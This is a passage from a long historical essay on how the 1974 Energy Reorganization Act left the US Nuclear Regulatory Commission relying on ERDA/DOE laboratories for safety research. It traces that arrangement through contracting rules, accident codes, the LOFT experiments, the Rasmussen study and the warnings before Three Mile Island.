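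The final version was weaker on research staff. The committee's bill would have transferred to the NRC everyone whose main job was confirmatory research, which checks the safety of licensed reactors, unless the White House budget office decided that ERDA needed them for reactor development. Under section 201(g), the conferees instead transferred only the research staff the budget office judged necessary for the NRC's confirmatory work, so that office would decide how many researchers the independent regulator started with.

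Section 205 required ERDA to supply any service that the NRC considered necessary, requested and paid for. On priorities, however, it required only that ERDA "cooperate," and it did not establish which agency would prevail if both wanted the same reactor in the same month. The committee wrote in its report that urgent safety work should come first, but the statute did not include this. The phrase "engaging in or contracting for" allowed the NRC to do experiments itself but did not require it to, and the Act provided no laboratory for them.

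The conferees also left out a provision that would have helped critics like Ford and Kendall. The committee's bill would have required the commission to give its existing technical studies to any party in a licensing or rulemaking hearing, including citizens' groups. It would also have required the commission to have a new study prepared if a party requested one in good faith and a licensing board found it reasonably necessary and in the public interest.

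The House approved the conference report on October 9, 1974, by 372 votes to 1, according to *Key Vote 93rd Congress > House > Vote 976* in Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Ford signed the bill two days later. ERDA and the NRC took over from the AEC on January 19, 1975.

### Staff, money and buildings

The table below shows how the Senate Committee on Government Operations expected in June 1974 that the AEC's resources would be divided. The figures for fiscal year 1975 (July 1974 to June 1975) are therefore plans.

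| | Regulator (NRC) | Developer (ERDA) |
|---|---|---|
| AEC's own staff in 1974 (7,439) | 1,400 in the Regulatory Division | 6,039 in the rest of the AEC |
| Planned staff, fiscal 1975 | 1,923 | 7,107, including 5,988 from the AEC |
| Employees of AEC contractors | None | About 85,000 |
| AEC technical facilities ($9.7 billion) | One laboratory, worth $1.7 million | All the others |
| Safety research staff (54) | The "vast majority" | Those needed for reactor development |
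| Planned budget, fiscal 1975 | $125.4 million in operating costs | $4,188 million in budget authority |

The regulator received almost a fifth of the AEC's government employees, a fairly good share, but none of the contractors' employees, who all went to ERDA along with the sites where they worked. Facilities were divided even more unevenly, with the regulator's one laboratory accounting for less than 0.02 percent of their total value.

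These totals also exaggerate what the NRC lost. Many of the 85,000 contractor employees made weapons or enriched uranium, and a reactor regulator had no use for the plants they worked in. In the budget plan for fiscal 1975, the AEC's military programs ($1,542 million) were slightly larger than its civilian energy programs ($1,453 million). The few facilities that could test the safety of light-water reactors mattered more to the NRC, and ERDA received the two main ones, LOFT and the Power Burst Facility.

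The regulators did better on funding. Their operating budget was due to rise from $54.4 million in fiscal 1974 to $125.4 million, including $53 million for safety research, which had not been in the Regulatory Division's budget before. The research money was probably the most valuable thing the NRC received, because a development official could no longer cut the regulator's research in favor of the breeder reactor, as Milton Shaw had done.

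The budget also continued a trend that had begun before the split. In fiscal 1969, the AEC spent $9 million on regulation, or 3.8 percent of its combined spending on developing and regulating civilian reactors. By fiscal 1974, it spent $54 million, or 14 percent. Much of the extra money went to a larger workload, because the number of nuclear plants operating, under construction or planned rose from 104 to 247 over the same period.

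The plans hardly changed over the summer. In its October memorandum, published by the White House, the budget office expected ERDA to have 7,124 employees and $4,193 million, and the NRC to have about 1,900 employees and $140 million. The NRC's $140 million matches the committee's June figure once construction and equipment are included.

However, the NRC soon needed more money, partly because it had lost the central administrative services that the AEC used to provide. In April 1975 Congress passed a bill authorizing extra funds. The Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill S. 994* lists $2.2 million for those services and for new duties under the Act, and another $3 million for special studies that the Act required. The NRC planned to have private organizations do many of the studies. This concerned the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which recommended using the government's own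 experts as far as possible. Most of the government's nuclear experts now worked for ERDA or its contractors.

The AEC's regulators had one laboratory, in New Brunswick, New Jersey. Its chemists analyzed uranium and plutonium samples, which helped the AEC keep track of material that someone might steal to make a bomb. The committee's June plan listed the laboratory as a facility of the new commission, but the NRC did not keep it, and by the late 1970s it was a Department of Energy laboratory on the Argonne site near Chicago. This left the NRC without a laboratory of its own, though the loss made little difference to reactor safety because the New Brunswick laboratory could not have tested a cooling system or a fuel rod.

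### What "in-house" research meant

The Senate Committee on Government Operations said its bill would give nuclear regulators, for the first time, "an in-house research capability" independent of the programs that promoted nuclear power. It described the people who would provide this capability as managers. These 54 people worked in the office for reactor safety research on the AEC's development side, and outside contractors performed all the research they managed, mostly at AEC sites.

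The research budget was $53 million, so each of the 54 would have overseen about $1 million of other people's work. The committee insisted that the new office be "considerably more than a skeletal staff of evaluators," and the Act allowed the NRC to do its own experiments. But the committee expected the whole reorganization to add only about $4 million a year to federal spending, mostly for the regulator's technical work. That could pay for more specialists, but not for test reactors comparable to those in Idaho.

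The claim was wrong if "in-house" means that the regulator's own employees do the research, but it is more defensible if it means that the regulator decides what to study. The NRC could have kept paying for the Oak Ridge fuel-rod experiments that Shaw's office dropped in 1971, and its own managers would have known the state of each project.

The Act changed much less for the scientists who did the experiments. They worked for contractors such as Aerojet in Idaho, which would now have two government customers for research, but only ERDA could replace a contractor as the operator of a laboratory. ERDA also had a strong interest in the liquid-metal breeder reactor, on which it planned to spend $473 million in fiscal 1975, nearly four times the NRC's operating budget.

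Congress gave the NRC one other way to build knowledge. Under section 202, the NRC would license new demonstration reactors that ERDA built to show that a design was ready for commercial use. It would also license certain storage facilities for highly radioactive waste. The AEC had not licensed its own reactors this way. The committee hoped that regulators would gain experience with new technology years before utilities applied to use it. It intended to exempt research and test reactors, including LOFT, whose safety remained ERDA's responsibility.

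### Why Congress kept the laboratories together

The Senate Committee on Government Operations explained that every research facility would go to ERDA because the development side had long experience managing these expensive installations. The committee also did not want the new research office to duplicate ERDA's work or take resources ERDA needed for its own safety research.

ERDA's purpose was another reason to give it the laboratories. The committee called the AEC's laboratories "an essential national resource" and expected them to work on basic physics and new energy sources as well as reactors. Oak Ridge and Argonne each did many kinds of work on one site. Giving a whole laboratory to the NRC would have taken much of that work away from the energy program, and dividing a site between the two agencies would have left one contractor answering to both.

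The committee also raised the possibility of separating civilian from military work. Its bill required ERDA and the Secretary of Defense to spend a year studying whether the weapons programs should move to the Defense Department. The move would have removed the largest single part of ERDA's budget, but it would not have given the regulators any test facilities.

The argument for keeping everything together was weakest for LOFT and the Power Burst Facility, which both existed to look for defects in light-water reactors. The committee acknowledged that they would have little use in ERDA's own programs, which concentrated on breeders and gas-cooled reactors, and said that ERDA should run them primarily for the regulator. By that reasoning, the NRC could have owned them. But both reactors were part of the Idaho station, and the NRC would probably have had to hire ERDA's contractor to run them.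 It would also have been operating two reactors while claiming to be only a regulator. Still, ownership would have settled whose work came first in the schedule, which section 205 did not.

The committee came closest to debating the general question in an argument about the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulated air and water pollution. The administration's bill would have moved EPA's research on cleaner car engines and power plant emissions to ERDA. The budget office planned to transfer $105 million of the agency's $112 million budget for pollution control research. In May 1974 Senators Edmund Muskie and Jacob Javits wrote to their colleagues on the committee opposing the move.

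They argued that a regulator must understand pollution-control technology to set sound limits on pollution, and that it gains this understanding by taking part in the research. They wrote that it was "not enough" for EPA to be able to "assess" what others had developed. Muskie added in a later letter that many of the engineers who worked on new car engines also advised the regulators of car emissions, who would lose that advice if the engineers moved to ERDA.

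Senator Henry Jackson agreed that EPA needed its own technical competence, but he worried about the effect on ERDA. Cars used about 40 percent of the country's oil, and he did not see how an energy agency could do its job without authority to work on engines. Muskie replied that ERDA could build up its own program without taking EPA's. In support, he noted that the nuclear half of the bill created a new research office inside the regulator. He did not mention that this office would have no laboratories, although his own argument suggested that it needed some.

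The committee sided with Muskie and Javits and struck out the transfer. It did not apply the same reasoning to the nuclear laboratories, most likely because EPA already had its research program, while the nuclear regulators had never had one. EPA could keep its researchers without anyone giving anything up, but giving the NRC a laboratory would have meant taking it from the agency that Congress was counting on to end the energy crisis.

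EPA's victory was only partial. In the final Act, the conferees left research on power-plant emissions with EPA but moved its research on alternative car engines to ERDA after all. For car engines, EPA kept "assessment or monitoring for regulatory purposes," the limited role that Muskie and Javits had said was not enough.

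## How does the NRC obtain research from laboratories it does not own?

The NRC pays laboratories to run experiments one project at a time. Its staff decide what they need to know before each project and judge the results themselves. The 1974 Act entitled the NRC to do this, but the two new agencies had to work out the terms.

The NRC and ERDA first reached an agreement on LOFT, the loss-of-coolant test reactor in Idaho. On August 8, 1975, NRC chairman William Anders and ERDA administrator Robert Seamans signed a memorandum under which ERDA would finish building LOFT and the NRC would direct the research there. According to the NRC's *Annual Report 1975*, this memorandum was to serve as a basis for other agreements about work at ERDA sites. The memorandum partly filled a gap in section 205, which required ERDA only to "cooperate" on priorities.

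The NRC and DOE signed a broader memorandum in February 1978 and replaced it in November 1998. NRC staff carry out the 1998 version by following Management Directive 11.7, which the NRC approved in July 2017 and still listed as active in February 2025. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Management of Agreements with Department of Energy Laboratories* counted 186 active agreements with the laboratories in July 2009, worth about $365 million in total, or roughly $2 million each. Many such agreements run for several years, so the NRC spent much less than $365 million in any one year.

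### One project, from question to result

Suppose a company wants approval to ship fuel that has spent longer than usual in a reactor. Long use makes the metal cladding more brittle, and vibration in transit might crack it. The company says the cladding will hold, but the NRC's licensing staff want their own evidence, so they ask the Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research for help.

The case is invented, but the research office did publish a contractor's report on this subject in about 2015. Most of the office's work starts with such a request. In *Research Activities FY 2015–FY 2017* (2016), the NRC estimated that the needs of its regulatory offices drove more than three-fourths of the research office's activities, and that orders from the commissioners drove about 10 percent.

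The office nominates one employee to manage the project. That employee must have relevant technical expertise and a federal certification in managing contracts. A contracting officer handles legal matters, and only that officer can change the price or scope of the work.

The project manager first looks for someone to do the work, and the directive lists the NRC's own staff, commercial firms, a federally funded center at the Southwest Research Institute, and the DOE laboratories as possibilities. To use a DOE laboratory, the manager has to explain in writing why a commercial source would not do. Acceptable reasons include rare skills, urgency, and special equipment, such as shielded rooms for handling used fuel. DOE does not accept outside work that would put its contractors in direct competition with private companies.

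In 1974 the Senate committee wanted to ensure that the laboratories would serve the regulator. These rules address the opposite concern, that NRC staff might turn to the laboratories without considering anyone else. The NRC Office of the Inspector General had recommended that staff research the market, document their reasons for choosing a laboratory, and have someone independent review those reasons. The 2017 directive requires the market research and a written justification, which the contracting officer must approve.

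A manager can also choose a laboratory because of what its staff learned in an earlier phase of the project, but the directive warns against relying on that knowledge for follow-on work without first checking the market. The warning makes sense because each phase a laboratory completes gives it knowledge that competitors lack, which makes it harder to replace.

Next, the manager writes a statement of work that sets out the tasks, reports and deadlines. If the project is likely to cost $150,000 or more, the manager also prepares a cost estimate, which the NRC does not share with the laboratory. Projects of $1 million or more need approval from a senior review group. The laboratory then proposes a method, a team and a price. The manager judges whether the method and team are suitable, while the contracting officer compares the price with the NRC's estimate. The laboratory must also meet the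 NRC's conflict-of-interest rules. After any negotiation, the laboratory revises its proposal.

Work normally starts once both sides have signed the agreement. For nuclear safety research, the agreement cites section 205 as its legal authority and should not normally last more than five years. Under this reimbursable agreement, the laboratory does the work and the NRC pays the cost, generally not in advance.

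From then on, only the project manager may give the laboratory technical direction, and only in writing. The manager can approve a method or shift effort from one task to another, but adding or dropping a task requires a change to the agreement. Every month the laboratory reports its progress, staffing and spending. The manager compares this report with the bill and can reject costs the laboratory cannot justify, in which case the NRC takes the money back. The manager normally evaluates the laboratory's performance once a year.

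This is a big improvement on the late 1960s, when the AEC's licensing staff could not always find out what a safety project cost. But the NRC's power over a laboratory is still mostly financial. If a project falls behind, the contracting officer can stop the work or end the agreement, but neither step produces the missing result. The NRC cannot hire or dismiss the laboratory's scientists, and it cannot move the work elsewhere if only one site has the necessary equipment.

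The NRC pays to dispose of the waste that is an essential part of its projects. It must also pay to clean up a facility used exclusively for one NRC project if that project is the only source of the leftover radioactivity.

When the laboratory delivers its report, the manager decides whether the quality is acceptable. The NRC publishes many such reports in a numbered series for contractors' work, with a notice that the views in them are not necessarily its own. The reports are not legally binding. In the shipping case, a licensing reviewer would compare the company's claims about the cladding with the laboratory's measurements. If the two differed, the reviewer could ask the company for an explanation or more data before the NRC decided whether the fuel could be shipped.

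### Confirmatory research and where the line blurs

Congress wanted the NRC's research to be clearly distinct from ERDA's. The NRC would do "confirmatory assessment" to support its regulatory decisions, while ERDA would do research and development. Companies would remain responsible for the research needed to show that their plants were safe, and the NRC would check their claims.

This division made sense because, if the NRC had helped design a safety system, it would later have had to judge its own work, as the AEC did. The agencies described their different aims in a later agreement on joint research, which appears online as Law Insider's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2005). The NRC wanted independent expertise for regulatory judgments, while DOE wanted to make nuclear plants more economical and reliable.

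Designers and regulators have different purposes, but the same experiment can serve both. For example, both can use a measurement of how quickly water cools hot fuel. In 1975 General Electric was running loss-of-coolant tests for boiling-water reactors in San Jose, California, and shared the sponsorship with the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research organization. Westinghouse had a similar arrangement with the NRC and EPRI for tests in Pittsburgh on pressurized-water reactors. Each company sold the type of reactor it was testing.

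Sharing the tests was practical because the companies already had suitable equipment and the NRC did not have to pay the full cost. But the NRC, like the AEC's licensing staff before it, got evidence from companies with an interest in the result. To protect its independence, the NRC needed people who understood the experiments well enough to notice if the test conditions favored the manufacturer.

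The NRC continued to work with the industry, signing a research agreement with EPRI in 1997. RadWaste Monitor reported that the two later extended it through September 2026. The agreement is non-binding, and each party can fund its own projects.

Congress made the distinction even less clear in 1977, when it amended the law to require the NRC to prepare a long-term plan for projects to develop new or improved safety systems. Such projects are developmental research by any ordinary definition, though planning them falls far short of building the systems.

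The NRC maintained in 1975 that existing data were sufficient to set cautious safety requirements. Its "confirmatory" research would reduce the remaining uncertainty and measure the safety margins more precisely, although the word suggests that researchers already know the answer. Better data could benefit plant owners because they might show that a requirement was stricter than necessary. For example, if a calculation underestimates how quickly water removes heat, it will predict fuel temperatures that are too high.

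Research can also reveal unexpected problems, as the Semiscale tests did in 1970. Licensing staff are unlikely to request a study of a problem nobody has thought of. The research office does some work on subjects it expects to matter in five to ten years, but in 2016 this was a small part of its program.

More recently, the NRC and DOE have tried to avoid paying for the same data twice. In a memorandum published by the NRC, they agreed that sharing information and costs, when it suited both agencies, would conserve resources. For new types of fuel, the NRC expects to receive test data from DOE and the industry. It may run its own confirmatory tests if those data are not enough for a safety decision, but it warns that this would affect the project's schedule. Its staff are working with DOE and applicants to reduce the chance that it will need such tests.

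Using existing data saves money and avoids needlessly repeating good experiments, but it makes the NRC's own testing a last resort. A reviewer who doubted the data would have to justify the cost and delay of a new test.

### How experiments become computer codes

The NRC can't test a main pipe break on a working nuclear plant, so it relies heavily on computer codes, programs that solve the equations describing how water, steam, heat and fuel behave in an accident. Codes of this kind had failed to predict the Semiscale results, and the NRC's early research program was largely an attempt to test and improve these codes.

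Researchers first studied the three stages of a loss-of-coolant accident separately: the original water rushes out, emergency water enters the core or escapes through the break, and the water that stays gradually covers the fuel again. An experiment on one stage has fewer variables, so it is easier to work out why a code's prediction was wrong.

For the first stage, Oak Ridge built a test loop with 49 electrically heated rods, each heated over 12 feet, the full length of a power reactor's core. The loop could operate at up to 2,250 pounds per square inch, about the pressure in a pressurized-water reactor. A failed pump seal held up the work from April to September 1975.

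Semiscale had gone wrong in the second stage. Battelle's laboratories in Columbus, Ohio, and the company Creare used one-fifteenth-scale reactor vessels to measure how much emergency water missed the core. The NRC planned larger tests at Battelle's Pacific Northwest Laboratories in Richland, Washington, with vessels at one-fifth and four-fifths scale. Limited funding was slowing construction, and the NRC did not expect to begin testing until 1978. Westinghouse tested the last stage in Pittsburgh, using 100 electrically heated rods.

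Researchers used the results to improve the codes and then planned to test the codes on a whole accident in LOFT. They would predict what would happen, run the experiment, and compare the prediction with the measurements. LOFT produced only 55 megawatts of heat, against about 3,500 in a large power plant, so a correct prediction would not prove that a code worked for a full-size reactor. But researchers would have more reason to trust a code that correctly predicted experiments of several different sizes.

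The NRC could then use a code to calculate either the most likely course of an accident or its course under the deliberately pessimistic assumptions required for licensing. The difference between the two results measured the safety margin. By the end of 1975, the NRC had concluded that its licensing methods for boiling-water reactors had an adequate margin for the first stage of an accident. It expected the corresponding data for pressurized-water reactors during 1976.

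### Who controls a code

Much of this work remains outside the agency. For example, Oak Ridge wrote and maintains SCALE, a code that NRC reviewers still use, which calculates how neutrons behave in nuclear fuel, among other things. DOE's own research has improved the code. NRC staff can run it to check an applicant's figures, and Oak Ridge also licenses it to companies and universities.

The NRC therefore does not have to ask Oak Ridge for every calculation, which makes its reviewers more independent than the AEC's were. They still need Oak Ridge's specialists to correct errors in SCALE and adapt it to new fuels. If an applicant and a reviewer both use the code, a mistake in it could give both the same wrong answer. Someone would have to compare its results with an experiment or a different code to catch the mistake.

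The NRC models loss-of-coolant accidents with a code called TRACE (TRAC/RELAP Advanced Computational Engine), named after two earlier codes, TRAC from Los Alamos and RELAP from Idaho. The NRC also has cooperative programs with foreign and domestic organizations to share the cost of experiments, obtain data and check its codes, since more users are more likely to notice an error.

DOE has also become a closer partner in this work. The Department of Energy (2019) announced an agreement to share expertise and computing resources with the NRC to speed up the deployment of advanced reactors. The agencies later added NRC's *Addendum No. 8 to the Memorandum of Understanding*, which covers the cooperative use of modeling and simulation tools. Good models are useful to a regulator whoever pays for them, but faster deployment is a promotional goal, and it could influence which models DOE improves first.

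### Less money for outside research

The plan for fiscal 1975 gave the regulator $53 million for safety research, or roughly $240 million in 2015 dollars, adjusted for consumer prices. In 2016 the research office reported that it typically had about $50 million a year for contracted work, not counting its own staff. The two figures may not cover exactly the same costs, but the NRC's budget for outside research had clearly fallen a long way, to about a fifth of the original plan after inflation.

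Some of this decline was reasonable. In the 1970s the NRC helped pay for large experiments to answer basic questions about emergency cooling, and it did not need to repeat them every decade. Once researchers had tested a computer code against those experiments, reviewers could use it for many plants. But a smaller budget makes it harder to maintain large test facilities, and laboratories have less reason to keep specialists when the NRC buys less of their time.

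The NRC hires commercial firms and universities as well as the DOE laboratories. In 1975 it was already paying for work at Creare and sharing costs with General Electric and Westinghouse. This gives it some choice of supplier for calculations and smaller experiments, but less when a project requires a test reactor or a place to handle highly radioactive fuel.

The research office's own staff has grown substantially. The original plan was for 54 managers with about $1 million each, or $4.5 million each in 2015 prices. By 2016 the office had about 220 employees and around $230,000 in contract money per employee. About 30 percent of the employees had doctorates and another 30 percent had master's degrees.

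The larger staff supervised contracts, but also analyzed accidents, studied operating plants and helped write technical standards. The NRC was buying much less research per employee and probably doing more of the analysis itself. That is closer to the "in-house research capability" that the Senate committee promised in 1974, although the NRC still depends on other organizations for large experiments.

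### Can the NRC still judge what it buys?

The arrangement works only if the NRC's staff know enough to ask the right questions and recognize a poor answer. A contracting rule can require the project manager to assess a laboratory's method, but the manager needs experience to do it well.

The NRC has recently been losing experienced staff. At a congressional hearing in May 2026, Commissioner Bradley Crowell said that "the people that we've lost are the very senior, most experienced folks," and that interns and fellows would replace them. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes his testimony and reports that the White House's fiscal 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs at the agency. Crowell was speaking about the NRC as a whole, so his remarks do not show how many researchers had left. But obtaining research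 from outside laboratories also requires experienced staff in the licensing offices, which request most of the research and use the results.

In April 2026 the NRC announced that its research office would remain separate from the licensing programs in a wider reorganization. The office's staff would give priority to research likely to help critical licensing and oversight projects. The NRC also said the program should be "right-sized" and make appropriate use of related work at the DOE laboratories. The office would gain the agency's technical training center and an apprenticeship program, which could help replace lost skills. These additions would enlarge the office without necessarily giving it more researchers.

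Using DOE's existing research is cheaper for the NRC than commissioning a new study, but it gives the NRC less control. NRC staff can choose the conditions for a test they order and insist on measurements that matter for safety, whereas they have to accept the conditions DOE chose if they use a study it has already paid for.

The Act offers limited protection against such changes. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026) notes that section 205 requires the office to exist but gives the commissioners broad latitude over its priorities. The commissioners could therefore keep the office and its director while greatly reducing its research.

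The program may also lose an outside check. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel that reviewed reactor hazards for the AEC, has reviewed the NRC's safety research every three years. *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the NRC published a rule on November 17, 2026, ending these regular reviews. The rule takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments.

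The NRC says the rule follows a presidential order to reduce the committee's work to the minimum required by law. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change would focus the committee's expertise on new and safety-significant issues. The commissioners could still ask the committee to review the research program, but they would decide whether and when their own agency's work is reviewed.

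## Did the borrowed expertise work when it was tested?

Three episodes in the late 1970s tested whether the NRC could regulate with mostly outside expertise: the long-delayed LOFT experiments, a large study of accident risks, and the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Such a regulator can miss a danger because nobody understands it, because those who understand it work for another agency, or because the regulator has the knowledge and does not act on it. The first problem requires more research, and the second is a reason to give the regulator its own laboratories. Neither remedy helps a regulator that overlooks what its own staff have written, which was the NRC's main failing before Three Mile Island.

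### Why LOFT was late

The AEC planned the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) reactor in 1962 for a single experiment. Operators would run a small pressurized-water reactor at full power, cut off its cooling, and show that the containment would hold the radioactive material even if the core melted. Commercial plants then grew so large that nobody could rely on containment alone. According to the OECD LOFT Project (1990), the international group that later took over the experiments, LOFT's purpose changed to testing whether emergency cooling would prevent a meltdown.

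Milton Shaw's division also wanted LOFT to meet the strict quality standards it was urging on the industry, which slowed construction further. The facility was not ready until 1976 and did not run its first test with nuclear heat until December 1978. That month, Time magazine reported critics' complaint that nobody had given a core cooling system a real test in 27 years of atomic power.

About thirteen of those nearly seventeen years passed under the AEC, when the regulators needed LOFT most and Shaw's division controlled it. The delay is therefore fair evidence that the wrong people controlled the expertise, but it is not conclusive. A regulator with its own laboratory would also have had to redesign the experiment once commercial plants outgrew it.

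After the split, ERDA and then DOE owned LOFT, the contractor EG&G Idaho ran it from 1976, and the NRC directed and paid for the experiments. The finished reactor was a scale model of a large Westinghouse plant, with one-fiftieth of its power and volume. Its fuel rods were about half the normal length, but unlike Semiscale's, they contained real nuclear fuel.

### What the first nuclear tests measured

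The first nuclear test took place on December 9, 1978, and Idaho National Engineering Laboratory's *Quick look report on LOFT nuclear experiment L2-2* describes it as meeting all its objectives. While the reactor was running at about half power, valves opened to imitate the complete break of a main inlet pipe, with water rushing out of both ends. The team repeated the test at about three-quarters power on May 12, 1979.

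*Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* (Leach and Linebarger, 1979) reports that the fuel cladding reached about 960 °F in the first test and about 1,190 °F in the second. The limit in the AEC's 1973 rule was 2,200 °F. Both peaks came within six seconds of the break, and a few seconds later water rewetted the cladding throughout the core and cooled it abruptly.

This early cooling happened before any emergency water entered the system. As hotter water reached the broken pipe, the flow out of the break dropped sharply. The main pumps were still running and briefly pushed more water toward the reactor than the break let out, so some of it went down and through the core. The emergency system began injecting water 12 to 14 seconds after the break and had refilled the core by 55 seconds.

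The computer codes had predicted the first rise in temperature but not the sudden cooling. Most of their errors were on the safe side. In the NRC's published comparison for the second test, all but one of the predicted peak temperatures were too high. A calculation with WREM, a model that used the cautious assumptions required for licensing, was too high by about 575 °C, or more than 1,000 °F. The exception, from a version of the Los Alamos code TRAC, was about 5 °C too low.

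The researchers then adjusted another code, RELAP4, until it reproduced the cooling in the first test, but the adjusted version again failed to predict the cooling in the second. They did not yet understand the process well enough to predict it. They also had to consider whether the thermometers attached to the rods had cooled while the cladding stayed hot. They concluded from other measurements, including the temperature of the steam above the core, that the cladding had cooled too.

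The implications for a commercial plant were less clear. Leach and Linebarger ran the adjusted code on a model of a full-size reactor and found the same early cooling. They concluded that licensing calculations were even more conservative than people had thought, and the laboratory passed this on to the NRC's licensing staff. But the OECD LOFT Project judged that the effect would probably matter much less in a full-size core. British participants shared that doubt, and in February 1984 LOFT ran a test they had proposed, which was designed to minimize the early cooling.

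LOFT's main result did not depend on this dispute. In its large-break tests, the emergency system controlled the temperature of a real nuclear core, and peak temperatures stayed well below those in licensing calculations. In June 1982 the team tested a worst case in which the flow through the core stagnated. The core overheated more severely than in a simple pipe break, but the NRC reported that no fuel rod ruptured.

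LOFT answered much of the question that had divided the AEC's experts in 1972, and the regulator got that answer from a reactor it did not own. The codes failed to predict the early cooling because no organization, including the laboratories that wrote them, understood it well enough. The LOFT evidence therefore suggests that the problem after 1975 was too little expertise, rather than expertise in the wrong agency.

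### When the NRC stopped paying

LOFT cost about $50 million a year to run, almost regardless of how many tests it did. That was close to the whole safety research budget planned for the NRC's first year. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended closing the reactor after at most two more years of tests unless someone else paid for it, and the NRC largely agreed.

In early 1982 DOE asked the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), to look for partners. Nine countries, including the United States, joined at the start, and Spain followed in 1984. They budgeted $91 million for eight experiments. DOE remained the operator, with EG&G as its contractor, but a board with a British chairman now approved the program. Britain, Italy and West Germany each shaped the conditions of particular tests. The NRC, which had directed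 the whole program, was now one of three American participants and defined one test left over from its own plans.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Loss of Fluid Test Facility* records that the nuclear tests ended in July 1985 with the deliberate melting of a bundle of fuel, which was close to what the AEC had planned in 1962. The NRC got the results for a fraction of their cost, but it gave up control over what the tests studied. It would have faced the same choice if it had owned LOFT, because the owner would have faced the same $50 million bill.

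### A study that ranked the dangers

In 1972 the AEC had begun a different kind of safety research, an estimate of how likely a serious reactor accident was. Nobody could say, and Congress would soon have to decide whether to renew the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability for an accident. The AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the study, and about sixty people worked on it. The AEC released a draft of the Reactor Safety Study, often called WASH-1400 after its report number, in 1974, and the NRC published the final version in October 1975. The NRC now describes it as the world's first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment.

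Rasmussen's team analyzed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, one of each light-water type. They listed events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe. For each event they drew an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safety system works or fails. To estimate how often a system would fail, they used a fault tree, which traces the failure back to causes such as a stuck valve, a loss of power or a staff mistake. They then multiplied the probabilities along each path through the event tree to estimate the likelihood of that sequence.

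For example, the study estimated the chance of a very small pipe break, between half an inch and two inches across, at about 1 in 1,000 per reactor per year. If the emergency water then failed one time in a hundred, the chance of both happening would be 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year. The chance of a large break was only about 1 in 10,000, so with equally reliable emergency systems, large breaks would lead to a melted core a tenth as often.

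The second number in such a calculation is harder to estimate, because a single cause can disable several systems at once. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to a seal around some cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and, by the NRC's account, nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor.

The study estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and found that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. It also found that small leaks, routine disturbances such as the loss of a pump, and human error contributed heavily to the risk, while the large pipe break, which had taken up most of the emergency cooling hearing, contributed less.

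The public focused instead on the executive summary, which compared the danger from a hundred nuclear plants with that from meteorites. Critics objected, and Representative Morris Udall pressed the NRC for an independent review. In 1977 the commission appointed a group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Its seven members included Herbert Kouts, who had been the first head of the NRC's research office, and Frank von Hippel, a physicist who had criticized the study.

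The Lewis group reported in September 1978. It praised the method and wanted the NRC to use it more, but concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. The group could not say whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low. It thought the executive summary described the study poorly and was easy to misuse.

The group also complained that the NRC had paid too little attention to the study's findings on small leaks, routine disturbances and human error. Neither the research office nor the licensing staff had given these subjects the priority their share of the risk justified.

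In January 1979 the commissioners accepted the review. They withdrew their endorsement of the executive summary and said they no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable, but they continued to support the method. This was a reasonable response to the criticism of the numbers, but it also made the study easier to dismiss. That was unfortunate, because the study's ranking of accidents was more useful to a regulator than the disputed total.

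A shortage of expertise explains the weak statistics, since nobody had done such an analysis of a nuclear plant before. But small leaks stayed low on the NRC's list even though the agency had the relevant knowledge. The agency had published the finding itself, and Saul Levine, who had managed the study's staff, was by then director of its research office.

The agency focused heavily on the large break. Licensing rules required applicants to analyze it in detail, and many engineers assumed that a plant able to survive the worst break could handle a smaller one. The critics of 1972 had concentrated on it too. By the time the Rasmussen study appeared, the NRC had inherited a research program, including LOFT, built to answer the critics' questions.

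### The accident at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor, a pressurized-water type designed by Babcock & Wilcox, shut down within seconds. A relief valve opened on the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped for more than two hours.

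Emergency pumps started automatically and could have replaced the lost water. But the operators judged how much water was in the reactor by the level in the pressurizer, and that level was rising. As the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam forced water up into the pressurizer. The operators had learned in training not to let this tank fill, so they cut back the emergency flow. The core overheated and about half of it melted, although engineers did not learn how much until years later.

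The Three Mile Island accident began with a small leak and became serious because of human error, a combination that the Rasmussen study had identified four years earlier. Only a small amount of radioactive material escaped, but Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, calls the accident the "single most important event" in the history of US nuclear power regulation.

### The warnings before the accident

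A very similar event had occurred in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox plant in Ohio. According to the President's Commission that investigated Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open there too, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency water. The reactor suffered no serious harm because it was at only 9 percent power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

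Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated the event, but neither told utilities what operators should do if it happened again. More than a year before the accident, one of the company's engineers warned in an internal memorandum that the same event at full power might well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel.

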